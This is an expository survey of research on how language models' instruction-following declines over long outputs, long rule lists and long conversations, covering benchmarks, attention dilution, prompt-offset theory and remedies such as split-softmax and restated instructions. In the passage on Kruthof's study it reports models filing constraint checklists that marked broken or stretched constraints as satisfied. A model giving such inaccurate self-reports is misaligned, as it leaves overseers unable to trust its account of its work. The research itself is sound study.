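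The base model could already match answers to requests about as well as the tuned model. It failed to answer because it gave other kinds of text, such as another request, a higher probability. Raising the probability of answers in general lets the model produce answers that fit the request.

Even training on one narrow task can make a base model follow other kinds of instructions. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 only on poems, and it won about 23 per cent of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, against 2 per cent for the base model. Hewitt reports that a model trained only on school mathematics problems usually responded to a request for tiramisu with a normal-looking recipe, but a model trained on chess games produced chess games whatever the request.

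The narrow training made the model better at following requests, but it also introduced a new habit. The mathematics problems used for training all ended with four hash signs and a number, and the model often ended unrelated answers the same way.

Karouzos and colleagues found both effects on a test of instructions that a program can check. Post-training reduced the variety of the answers, and 83 per cent of that reduction remained when they looked only at answers that followed the instructions. The lost variety was therefore mostly different ways to comply, rather than mistakes.

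The formula for preference training allows the same combination. Suppose a base model leaves the culprit unrevealed in 18 per cent of its detective stories when the user asks it to, and suppose γ is 3. If we treat each of the two endings as a single option, cubing the odds alone would cut compliance to about 1 per cent. If raters also reward compliance enough to multiply the odds by 1,000, compliance rises to 91 per cent. Three equally good opening lines with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would still shift to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

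The outcome therefore depends on whether training rewarded the kind of instruction the user gives. Training probably often rewards models for meeting common requirements, such as a word limit. It may give little or no reward for following an odd request about a plot, and then the sharpened prior makes the model less likely to follow it. The tests with reversed labels showed a similar split. Instruction tuning made PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to follow reversed ones.

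## How compliance changes as the output gets longer

A task can have a long output, a long conversation or a long list of rules. If a user asks for a whole novel at once in which nobody learns who the murderer was, nearly all the text after the instruction is the model's own. If the user builds up the novel over weeks of conversation, the user's later messages and the output of any software tools also come after the instruction. If the user gives 80 rules for a single chapter, the output may be short, but it has to satisfy many requirements at once. Experiments often change two of these lengths together, so a fall in compliance can have several causes.

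### Long single outputs

LongGenBench, a 2024 benchmark, asked models for texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens made up of many similar parts, such as a diary with regular entries or a description of every floor of a skyscraper. Seven requirements applied to particular parts, so the diary entry for June 29, for example, might have to mention the wife's birthday. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that compliance fell noticeably after about 4,000 tokens and kept falling toward 16,000. Qwen2-72B, an open model, met 24 per cent of the requirements in the 16,000-token version. About 45 per cent of the long answers broke down into repetition.

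Part of the low score comes from the benchmark's scoring rules. Some requirements covered a run of entries and were met only if every entry complied, so a single failure was enough to fail the whole requirement. Models also failed any requirement for a part they never wrote. Qwen2-72B wrote 94 per cent of the parts in the shorter version but only 66 per cent in the longer one.

These failures were mostly omissions. A model could leave the birthday out of a diary entry because it was drawn toward ordinary entries or because it lost track of the date, and the entry would look ordinary either way.

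*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks of up to 500 sections. Some tasks required certain sections to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword or follow a given theme. The 500-section task had 100 such sections, and no model wrote more than 40 of them correctly. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 sections than when asked for 200.

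Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The others included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and all of them date from 2024 or 2025. The figure of 40 is therefore a poor guide to what the leading models can do now.

It also provides little evidence about compliance with unusual instructions, because the models left out so much of the text. One task was to write a novel of about 20,000 words in 100 sections. The table shows averages over five attempts.

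| Model | Words written | Sections written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 21 |
| LongWriter-8B, trained for long outputs | 6,320 | 45 |

Some models stopped early and added a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Others wrote the opening sections and then skipped to the last one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were short and almost identical in length, with a standard deviation of about 3 words, which looks like a default rather than a random slip. Novels are long, so the default can't have come from the genre. The models' answers were closer to the usual length of a chat reply.

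He and colleagues then changed the token scores as the model wrote. Their software blocked the end-of-text token until the final section, blocked polite closing phrases, and raised the score of the next section's title when it was due. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 15,651 words on average instead of 445, and a model judge gave the stories the same average quality score as before. So the model could continue but gave stopping too high a probability. However, the software kept count of the sections, so the result doesn't show that the model could follow an unusual plot for 15,000 words.

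*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on seven tasks with target lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. These included repairing badly formatted code, writing a biography from a list of facts, and putting shuffled paragraphs back in order. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score, 54.56 per cent, and performance declined for 8,000-token outputs. The score of LongWriter-GLM4-9B, another model trained for long outputs, fell from 24.6 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 18.5 per cent at 8,000.

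Longer targets in LongWeave also come with more facts to include or more faulty lines to repair, so its scores reflect both the length of the output and the number of requirements. Many failures are again omissions, such as missing facts, or answers cut short because a reasoning model never finished reasoning. The benchmark is also a weak test of the pull toward typical text, because most of its tasks reward conventional writing. The news articles, for example, have to follow the Associated Press style guide.

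### Decline in a text with no genre

If a long detective story stops following its instructions, the cause may be the genre rather than the length. Kutomanov's experiment removes genre by using lists of random nouns, ten to a line. The model must apply rules such as "lake -> stone", which means replacing every "lake" with "stone", and copy everything else. A program can therefore determine the correct word at every position. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was given 2,958 lists of 20 to 10,240 words, with up to 256 rules. The lists contained 642,430 words to replace.

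Accuracy was nearly constant at the start of an answer and then fell steeply. Kutomanov fitted a model that adds up separate effects on the log-odds, which makes it possible to compare several kinds of load.

| Change in the task | Effect on the odds of a correct replacement |
|---|---|
| The word comes twice as far into the answer, after the early stretch | Divided by about 14 |
| The text is twice as long, above roughly 270 words (measured at the start of the answer) | Divided by about 5 |
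| There are twice as many rules | Divided by about 1.5 |
| The rule is between 65th and 128th on the list instead of first | Divided by about 3 |
| Every word needs replacing instead of hardly any | Divided by more than 10,000 |

Suppose a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of replacing the 400th word correctly. If the odds fall 14-fold each time the word's position doubles, the chance is 98.6 per cent at the 800th word, 83 per cent at the 1,600th and 25 per cent at the 3,200th. The model could look completely reliable in a test of short answers and still fail most of the time near the end of a long one.

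The last row of the table shows that the number of rules alone can be misleading. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right when the text was made from only eight different words, but nearly all of them right when it was made from 64, even though that text was longer.

The effect of position has two sources. In 34 per cent of the answers, the model lost its place in the text or stopped before the end, and Kutomanov counted every later replacement as an error. These replacements account for about 180,000 of the 642,430 words, or 28 per cent. The other errors are individual words that the model got wrong, or lines where it dropped or added a word.

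The risk of losing the place also rose as the answer went on. Doubling the length of the text raised the odds about 11-fold, whereas a constant risk per line would have roughly doubled them.

A list of random nouns has no genre, and neither do the running totals that Sinha and colleagues used, yet compliance fell sharply with length. So a decline in compliance over a long story is not by itself evidence that the model is drifting toward a typical story.

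The task still has one tempting wrong answer, which is to copy "lake" unchanged. Kutomanov scores each word only as right or wrong, so the results don't show how often this happened. The experiment rules out genre as the cause, but it doesn't rule out every kind of pull toward a familiar continuation.

### Long lists of rules

When a model is given many rules, its measured compliance depends heavily on whether researchers score each rule separately or count only the answers that meet every rule. Kutomanov cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o met a single formatting rule 94 per cent of the time. With ten rules at once, it met each rule 85 per cent of the time on average, but met all ten in only 21 per cent of its answers. If errors on different rules were independent, the expected figure would be 0.85¹⁰, or 20 per cent. Most of the fall from 94 to 21 per cent therefore comes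 from counting only answers that met all ten rules, since average compliance per rule fell by just 9 percentage points.

The same arithmetic applies to a 2026 test by Eliav, also described by Kutomanov, in which five models almost never followed every rule once they had 80. A model that followed each rule 95 per cent of the time would follow all 80 less than 2 per cent of the time.

In the IFScale test, models had to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. Given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68 per cent of them. When the list was long, most errors were omissions, which leave a report that still looks normal.

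Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, combined formatting rules with arithmetic problems. OpenAI's o4-mini followed a single rule every time when it had no arithmetic to do. Given five rules, it followed them all in 55 per cent of answers, and in 32.5 per cent when it also had to solve three problems. Compliance also depended on the type of rule. All three models in the study obeyed a ban on commas every time, even when it was one of five rules, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 highlighted the required number of sections only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

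Some rules also make one another harder to follow. All three models did worse than usual on pairs of rules that combined a word limit with a fixed number of bullet points. Kutomanov used word replacements because they don't interfere with one another. He estimates that GPT-4o mini can apply 37 or 38 of them with 95 per cent accuracy when the rest of the task is as easy as possible, but 18 or 19 when every word has to change.

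### Endings and prohibitions

Two studies from the spring of 2026 seem to disagree about which instructions models fail to follow. Mittal found that in single answers, models often broke rules about how to end the answer but rarely broke prohibitions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that models broke prohibitions more as conversations grew longer but kept following positive requirements.

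In the main experiment, Mittal gave o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B prompts from IFEval, each with one formatting rule and a task, such as writing an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added an unrelated second task to the same prompt, such as answering a trivia question, solving an arithmetic problem or summarizing a news article.

The models followed 86 to 89 per cent of the rules without a second task. Adding a single arithmetic problem lowered compliance by 2.5 percentage points for o4-mini, 7 for Llama and 10.7 for DeepSeek. When the rule was to end with an exact phrase, compliance fell by 17 points for o4-mini and Llama and by 50 for DeepSeek. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall, and compliance with the ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points. There were only six prompts for each rule, so a single prompt that always fails is enough to cause a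 drop of 17 points.

Length probably didn't cause these failures, because the arithmetic problem increased the average answer only from 538 to 624 tokens. Mittal read 187 answers that did the second task correctly but broke a rule. In 44 of them, the model wrote the required ending and then kept writing. For example, o4-mini had to end a rap about Alexander the Great with "Peace!" and write nothing after it. It ended the rap correctly, then summarized the news article from the second task.

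The model applied the instruction, but only to the rap and not to the whole answer. It could have satisfied both requests by writing the summary first, but a person might easily have made the same choice. In most of the other failures, the model followed the rule in one part of the answer but not in the other. After rewriting a sentence without commas, DeepSeek used two commas in its solution to an arithmetic problem. The commas were a return to normal punctuation, but the misplaced ending was not a move toward any obvious default.

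Gamage studied conversations in which a model investigates a fault in a web application. In the second turn, the model reads a file containing eight rules about the form of its replies. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checks the report against the rules. Gamage tested 12 models but recorded results for individual rules for only four of them. The table shows three of those four models, and each percentage is based on 30 conversations.

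| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 → 25 | Nemotron 120B, turn 5 → 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 → 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100% | 37 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100% | 57 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100% | 43 → 87% | 47 → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20% | 77 → 63% | 60 → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 93% |
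| No headers | 100 → 87% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| No first person | 100 → 97% | 100 → 97% | 100 → 93% |
| No "however" | 100 → 100% | 100 → 97% | 100 → 100% |

In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16. The study's summary emphasizes this result but describes it as a drop in compliance with prohibitions in general. Compliance with the bans on headers, the first person and "however" never fell below 87 per cent in any of the four models, and Gemma 4 31B followed every rule almost perfectly throughout.

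The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both found that models nearly always obey a ban on a particular word. Both also found that models can struggle with endings, since Qwen 3.5 followed the audit tag requirement least often. Mistral Large 3 did not struggle with endings, perhaps because each of its replies had only one task and therefore one obvious place to end.

The remaining difference is mainly about bullet points, where the distinction between requirements and prohibitions does not hold. The rule in Gamage's file, "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", is both. Mittal's rule was a requirement to use an exact number of bullet points, and it was also among the rules for which compliance fell most, by 11 to 44 points.

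In one of Mittal's examples, o4-mini correctly used three bullet points to suggest three names for a dog, then used four more for a calculation about balloons. In both studies, the models added bullet points where a chat assistant typically would, to organize technical or numerical details. This habit explains the failures better than whether the rule was worded as a requirement or a prohibition. It also fits the earlier results from Inverse IFEval, where models had difficulty giving advice without a list.

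These errors move toward a default of chat assistants, though not necessarily of written reports. Neither study measured how often the models use bullet points when no rule mentions them. The models may have followed the bans on "however" and the first person only because they rarely use either in a technical report.

Earlier replies could explain why most of the positive requirements held in Gamage's conversations. Once several replies have begun with "STATUS:", the next one is more likely to do the same. Nemotron 120B included the incident number in 37 per cent of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25, which is hard to explain if instructions only lose influence over time. A reply with bullet points would also make further bullet points more likely. Mittal's models wrote only one answer each, so they had no earlier replies to copy.

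Gamage favors attention dilution as the explanation for the failures, with the rules receiving a smaller share of the model's attention as text accumulates, but accepts that copying could also explain the experiment's results. One way to separate the two explanations would be to remove the errors from the earlier replies, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-total test.

The length of the conversation clearly affected compliance, but it can't explain all the failures. At turn 5, when the conversation contained only a few thousand tokens, Mistral Large 3 already broke the ban on bullet points in 27 per cent of reports and Qwen 3.5 in 40 per cent. In a second version of the experiment, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions to the prompt. This lowered Mistral's compliance at turn 5 from 73 to 50 per cent but made no difference at turns 10, 13 and 25, so the amount of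 text alone evidently doesn't determine compliance.

### Rules that models can repeat but still break

A model may break a rule because it can no longer retrieve the rule from the conversation. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this by asking models to repeat their instructions. Seven models each developed research proposals from 38 briefs. Every brief had five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit, and a few forbidden approaches. In the main condition, the user then pressed for improvements over several turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."

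After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation. These restatements were 97 per cent accurate, and most of the errors came from a length limit on one model's answers. Yet many final proposals didn't fully respect the constraints that the model had just restated. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 8 per cent of GPT-5.4's conversations and 93 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 42 to 99 per cent.

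These rates overstate the problem, because a proposal counted as non-compliant even if it only stretched one constraint. Claude Opus, which judged the proposals, put 91 per cent of the non-compliant ones in this milder category. Depending on the model, only 3 to 15 per cent of individual constraints were stretched or broken. But human raters who checked a sample of 109 proposals were stricter than Claude, and found an outright violation in 8 per cent of those written in a single turn and 37 per cent of those written under pressure.

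The original brief was still in the conversation when the models restated it, so the test shows only that they could find and copy the constraints. They may have given those constraints little weight while writing. Even so, losing the instruction is unlikely to explain their non-compliance. Reminding the models of the brief after the second and fourth turns lowered the rate of non-compliance from 55 to 36 per cent for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93 to 92 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

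The timing also suggests that length is not the main cause. Kruthof scored every turn for two of the models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals were non-compliant 42 per cent of the time after the first turn and 79 per cent after the second, when the user had asked for an improvement only once. The rate then rose more slowly, to 87 per cent after the fifth. It did not jump like this when the user just wrote "Continue." GPT-5.4's rate stayed at or below 21 per cent.

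The errors clearly tended toward larger and more complicated studies. Proposals written under pressure averaged 14.6 methodological elements, compared with 9.7 for those written in one turn. Models broke resource limits most often, at 20 per cent, and prohibitions least often, at 2.5 per cent. The models may have been drawn toward the typical ambitious research proposal, but the user had also asked for more components. Without proposals written under the same pressure but with no constraints, there is no way to tell how much of the growth came from the models' own defaults.

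The final prompt asked for a checklist of the constraints. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which one of the five commercial models had stretched or broken a constraint, and the checklist never reported a problem. It mentioned the constraint in 229 cases and marked it as satisfied in 223 of those.

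## What guides the text as the prompt's influence fades

In Kruthof's experiment, models restated a brief almost perfectly and then wrote proposals that violated it. So an instruction can still be in the context, and easy to retrieve, while having little effect on the next sentence. This may be partly because the prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as an answer grows.

### Attention dilution

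Suppose a network gave every earlier token the same attention weight. The prompt's share of the total would then be

share = P ÷ (P + t)

where P is the length of the prompt and t is the number of tokens generated since. A 200-token prompt has half the weight after 200 generated tokens, 9 per cent after 2,000 and about 1 per cent after 20,000, which is roughly the length of a 15,000-word story. This shrinking share is called attention dilution.

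Real networks spread their attention unevenly. Attention weights depend on the exponential of a score, so a modest difference in scores can offset a large amount of later text. For a 200-token prompt to keep half the weight after 20,000 later tokens, each of its tokens needs 100 times the weight of a later token. That takes a score only 4.6 higher (the natural logarithm of 100). Dilution therefore doesn't have to stop a model from following an instruction, but the network must have learned to give prompt tokens much more weight than later ones.

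### Drift in conversations

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. To check whether a copy was following its prompt in a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and used a program to score the answer.

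Across 200 conversations, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters followed its system prompt less and less as each one went on. GPT-3.5's adherence fell less, by about 10 per cent. The Llama model also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it could only have inferred from the partner's messages.

The researchers then tracked one attention head, a single attention operation within a layer, in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share of its attention on the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Uniform dilution would instead lower the share with every token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

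Li and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified model. In this model, generated tokens stay within the same narrow range of internal directions as the prompt, while a user's messages can widen that range. But they assume in their proof that attention operations keep tokens within the range, which is close to assuming the result.

If the plateau held in general, a single long story would suffer less from dilution than a long conversation. But one head over 12 conversations is weak evidence that it does. Kutomanov also found steep declines within single answers, where no user interrupted.

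### The same text after different prompts

If two prompts lead to two different stories, it is hard to tell whether the model is responding to the prompt or to the story. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) avoids this problem by putting the same Wikipedia passage after both prompts, which might differ only in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris. Any difference in the network's internal state during the passage must then come from the prompt, and Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset.

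The offset shrank roughly as a power of the distance t from the prompt:

offset ∝ t^(−α)

If attention were uniform, the prompt's share would fall with an exponent α of 1. Beyond the first layers, trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, the offset keeps 25 per cent of its size when the distance grows tenfold and 6 per cent when it grows a hundredfold, compared with 10 per cent and 1 per cent at an exponent of 1.

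A prompt can influence a late position indirectly, through the tokens in between, which carry some of its information. Xiang calls this relay. In untrained networks of the same design, relay accounted for most of the late offset beyond the first layer, and the exponents were only about 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the prompt's influence fade faster.

The fading may be good prediction rather than a defect. The Wikipedia passages had nothing to do with the prompts, so a model that predicts text well should learn to ignore the prompts. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passages, the prompt's influence faded more slowly in the deeper layers of the trained Pythia models, perhaps because the recent text was less useful. The influence of an instruction that stays relevant throughout a story might fade at a different rate.

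A bigger difference between the prompts made a larger offset, but the offset shrank at almost the same rate. In the last layer measured in one model, the exponent was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang also raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens enough to cancel the dilution. In the same model, this lowered the last-layer exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong boost to the beginning of the passage lowered it only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution matters, at least in these models, which had no more than 1.5 billion parameters and no post-training. The passages were also at most about 2,000 tokens long.

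### What the theorem says about long text

Xiang proves an upper limit on the offset for a broad class of networks:

offset after t tokens ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) ÷ t

Here L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. Since t grows faster than any power of its logarithm, the bound goes to zero. If two prompts are followed by exactly the same text, and that text is long enough, the model's next-token predictions become practically identical.

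The limit is informative only when the text length t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where P is the prompt length and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, Δ was typically 17 or 18, so e^Δ is more than 20 million. With a 30-token prompt, the text would have to be far longer than 700 million tokens. The gap was even larger in deeper layers. The theorem therefore neither predicts the measured exponents nor conflicts with them.

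It also applies to one token at a time, and small influences can add up. Suppose the prompt changes the choice of the token at position t with a probability of 1/t. At the thousandth token, the probability is only 0.1 per cent. But between the 1,000th and the 10,000th token, the prompt would still change about 2.3 choices on average, and a single changed token can determine who the murderer is in a story.

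### Attention is a poor measure of influence

The attention a prompt receives is one possible measure of its influence. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) use it as part of an index that warns of trouble in long outputs. Falling attention to the prompt has a weight of 40 per cent in the index, and two other warning signs make up the rest. They report that the index predicts declining task performance well in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

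Attention to the prompt can be a useful warning signal, but Xiang found that it often gave a misleading picture of the prompt's influence. It matched the decay of the offset only during a short period early in training. Before that, it didn't reflect the information that arrived by relay. Later in training, much of the attention went to the first token and to punctuation, which carry little information about the particular prompt. The plateau that Li and colleagues observed was also in attention, so it doesn't show that the system prompt's influence stayed constant within a reply.

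In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by looking at output probabilities. They had a Llama 3.1 base model write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. Then they ran the same poems through the model after a different prompt and compared each token's probability with its original value. One prompt reworded the request for a poem, and another presented the poem and asked for a rating.

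With these prompts, the average change in a token's probability was 0.010 after the reworded request and 0.034 after the request for a rating. The effect of the rating prompt faded as the poem went on, falling from 0.041 at the 10th token to 0.020 at the 100th on the fitted curve. The pattern was similar in two of the four other models tested, but in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 the curves for the two kinds of prompt did not converge. So the prompt's influence need not vanish within 100 tokens.

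Averages like these can hide the effect of an unusual instruction. Most words in a detective story, for example, would be equally likely whether or not the user wanted the culprit revealed. It would be better to compute each word's probability in the same story under both instructions, and compare the results only where the culprit's name could appear.

### Influence carried by the text

In these experiments, the same text follows both prompts, and it may not have been generated from either. In ordinary use, the prompt influences the text, which then influences what follows. If a user asks for a story in French, the first sentence will probably be in French, which makes a second French sentence likely even if the request has no further direct effect.

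To look for this effect, Xiang let two small base models write freely, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of two prompts a model had started from, given only a short stretch of late text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could identify the prompt's language with 81 per cent accuracy for one model and 84 per cent for the other, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It found no trace of a changed detail, a paraphrase or a newswire style in the prompt. The test used only three scenes and the classifier only counted words, so it could easily have missed subtler traces.

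Even the language sometimes changed, with the Qwen model switching in 4 to 11 of the 32 texts per scene, mostly to Chinese, its usual language. A model can therefore return to a default even when the earlier text follows a different pattern, and after a switch the new text supports the default too.

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the content of earlier text matters, not just its length. The researchers gave 23 models either parts of a long programming session or, as a control, meaningless filler of the same length. They then asked the models questions such as which programming language they liked best. After the real session, 17 of the 23 models were noticeably less likely to answer in the cautious style of a chat assistant than after the filler. A session on an unrelated subject had a similar effect.

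The shift was already present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily afterwards, which is hard to explain by gradual dilution. Its size is uncertain, because when Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, the five language models that scored the answers disagreed even on the average direction of the change. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted strongly and GPT-6 hardly at all.

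### Why an ending is harder to keep than a style

The text of a detective story can reinforce some of the prompt's instructions. If the user wants a first-person narrator and short sentences, every page that complies makes the next one more likely to comply. An instruction to leave the culprit unrevealed gets no such reinforcement, because the first 15,000 words can look the same whether or not the story ends with a solution. Their clues and suspects even make a solution more likely, since most stories with clues and suspects have one.

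The odds model can include this by treating the text so far as further evidence:

odds of compliance = prior odds × weight of the instruction × weight of the text so far

The table uses the earlier example, with prior odds of 1 to 199 and an instruction weight of 2,000. All the numbers are invented. The second column of numbers halves the logarithm of the instruction's weight to represent fading. In this example, conventional clues are five times as common before a solution as before an open ending, and an opening that announces an unsolved case is 50 times as common before an open ending.

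| Text before the last chapter | Compliance at full weight | Compliance at half the log-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no hint either way | 91% | 18% |
| Conventional clues and suspects | 67% | 4% |
| Narrator says on page one that nobody ever solved the case | 99.8% | 92% |

In the last row, the opening makes the instruction part of the story, so compliance depends much less on the prompt. This suggests asking for an early sentence or scene that commits the story to its unusual ending. That would spoil some plots, but a less obvious one, such as a scene showing that the narrator clearly wasn't present for the crime, might also help.

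Prohibitions have a similar weakness. A report may lack bullet points simply because its author had no use for them, so their absence gives the model little evidence that it should keep avoiding them. A required opening, by contrast, is visible in every reply, as "STATUS:" was in Gamage's conversations.

### Instructions against a repeated pattern

Text the model has already written can also work against the instruction. Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how strong this effect can be in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. In their test, a user tells the model to answer every question in a certain way, for example with "USA". The conversation then contains 1 to 50 scripted replies in which the assistant does something else, such as answering "EU". The user then asks one more question, and the model writes its own reply.

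The study covered 13 models. Five of the instructions asked for a fixed phrase, and eight asked for a task, such as translating the question into Russian when the earlier replies had translated into French. The table shows how often selected models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
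| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 models | 27% | 43% |

The models differed widely, and their scores on a difficult science test did not predict the differences. The Llama result shows that a model can resist 50 contrary examples, although Camassa and Shiller can't say why this one does. Post-training seems to have some effect. In OLMo 3.1, compliance on the tasks was 4 per cent after instruction tuning and 22 per cent after preference training, and further reinforcement learning did not increase it.

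Models followed instructions to write varied text more reliably than instructions to repeat a phrase. In a follow-up, the researchers asked three models to write short passages about a fixed topic, regardless of the question. Compliance was at least as high as on the original tasks. When the models had to classify each question with a single word, compliance was closer to that for fixed phrases, even though they had to read the question. A story is varied text, so the results for fixed phrases probably overstate the risk for fiction.

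The scripted replies are also an extreme case. If a model followed the instruction from the start, its own replies would support the instruction instead of breaking it 50 times. The experiment shows what can happen after a run of mistakes, but not how often the first mistake occurs.

### Copying and the genre prior

Many failures that look like a pull toward the genre may instead come from copying earlier text. In one test, Camassa and Shiller instructed models to answer "The earth is round", but the scripted replies earlier in the text said it was flat. The models' training also favored the round earth, yet the earlier replies often overrode the instruction, and models gave the instructed answer only 33 per cent of the time on average.

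The default did affect compliance, which was 23 per cent when the researchers swapped the two sentences so that the instruction asked for the flat earth. Claude Opus 4.6 was far more sensitive to the content. Across the tests about the earth and about being helpful, it followed 87 per cent of instructions that agreed with its training and 6 per cent of those that didn't.

In a long document, copying and the genre prior sometimes predict the same thing and sometimes the opposite.

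| Text so far | What copying favors | What the usual form favors |
|---|---|---|
| A chat reply that has already broken a ban on bullet points | More bullet points | More bullet points |
| Ten chapters told in reverse order | Another step back in time | A return to normal order |
| A detective story that has reached its last chapter | No particular ending | The culprit's name |

In the first row, a researcher could not separate the two causes by counting bullet points. The first slip is more informative because the model had no earlier slip to copy. A high rate of first slips points to a default or a lost instruction, while a jump in the rate after the first slip points to copying.

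In the second row, the two causes work against each other, so copying protects the unusual form. The texts that switched language in Xiang's test would be cases where this protection failed.

In the last row, the story has only one ending, so the model usually has no earlier ending to copy. An exception is a story in which each chapter ends by solving a small puzzle, since copying that pattern would favor solving the main puzzle too. In other stories, a revealed culprit is better evidence for the genre prior than a bullet point is, provided that the model hasn't lost the instruction.

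### Adding attention to the prompt

Since dilution lowers the prompt's share of attention, one remedy is to raise it again. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, does this at every attention operation while the model writes. If π is the total weight on the system prompt, the software changes the weights as follows:

new weight of a prompt token = old weight × π^k ÷ π

new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − π^k) ÷ (1 − π)

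The method raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, and all the weights still add up to one. The exponent k lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 changes nothing. At k = 0.5, a share of 1 per cent rises to 10 per cent, and a share of 25 per cent rises to 50 per cent. The relative boost is therefore largest when the prompt's share has fallen the most.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt during the conversation and with classifier-free guidance, which uses the same formula as context extrapolation but removes the system prompt from the second run. All three methods improved compliance, but stronger settings lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test. For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax improved compliance at least as much as the others. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but became less effective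 as the conversation continued.

Xiang tried a simpler boost on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models that had to answer only in French for 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31 to 94 per cent in the smaller model, and from 84 per cent to between 94 and 100 per cent in the larger. In the larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text.

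As a side effect, the larger model discussed the instruction itself in the second half of 56 to 69 per cent of its outputs, up from 19 per cent. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In eight-turn conversations, where replies could end naturally, the problem mostly disappeared after the first reply, but the gain in French was too small to be sure it was real.

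Users of commercial chatbots can't change the model's attention weights, so these methods are mainly for developers. Researchers have also tested them mostly on instructions that apply to every reply, so it's unclear whether they would preserve an instruction about an ending that comes 15,000 words later.

### Restating the instruction

Anyone can repeat an instruction to put a copy close to the text it should affect. In Li and colleagues' comparison, repeating the system prompt worked worse than split-softmax early in the conversation but better late in it, and took up a substantial part of the context window.

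A single reminder can be enough to restore a style. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that stated that the model was an AI assistant without personal preferences and included a correctly formatted command. Afterwards, nearly all the models again answered questions about their preferences in the cautious style. This is not very surprising, since the reminder had just given them the answer.

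Compliance rose by 8.1 percentage points on four output formats that the reminder did not mention. An exchange with the same structure but no reminder about being an assistant did just as well. Part of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the earlier text, regardless of what the interruption contains. A test of reminders needs this comparison.

The wording of a reminder may also matter. In another of Camassa and Shiller's tests, the user asked the model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern, then asked the final question. The prediction request therefore mentioned both. Compliance with fixed phrases rose from 10 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 41 to 14 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It seems safer for a reminder to state only what the text should do, without naming the unwanted form.

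### Writing in sections from an outline

The user can't restate an instruction partway through a single long answer, but can if the work is divided into several requests. For a mystery story whose culprit must stay unrevealed, the model first writes an outline, the user checks that its last entry doesn't reveal the culprit, and the model then writes one section per request. The user can repeat the instruction in the final request, just before the model writes the ending it applies to.

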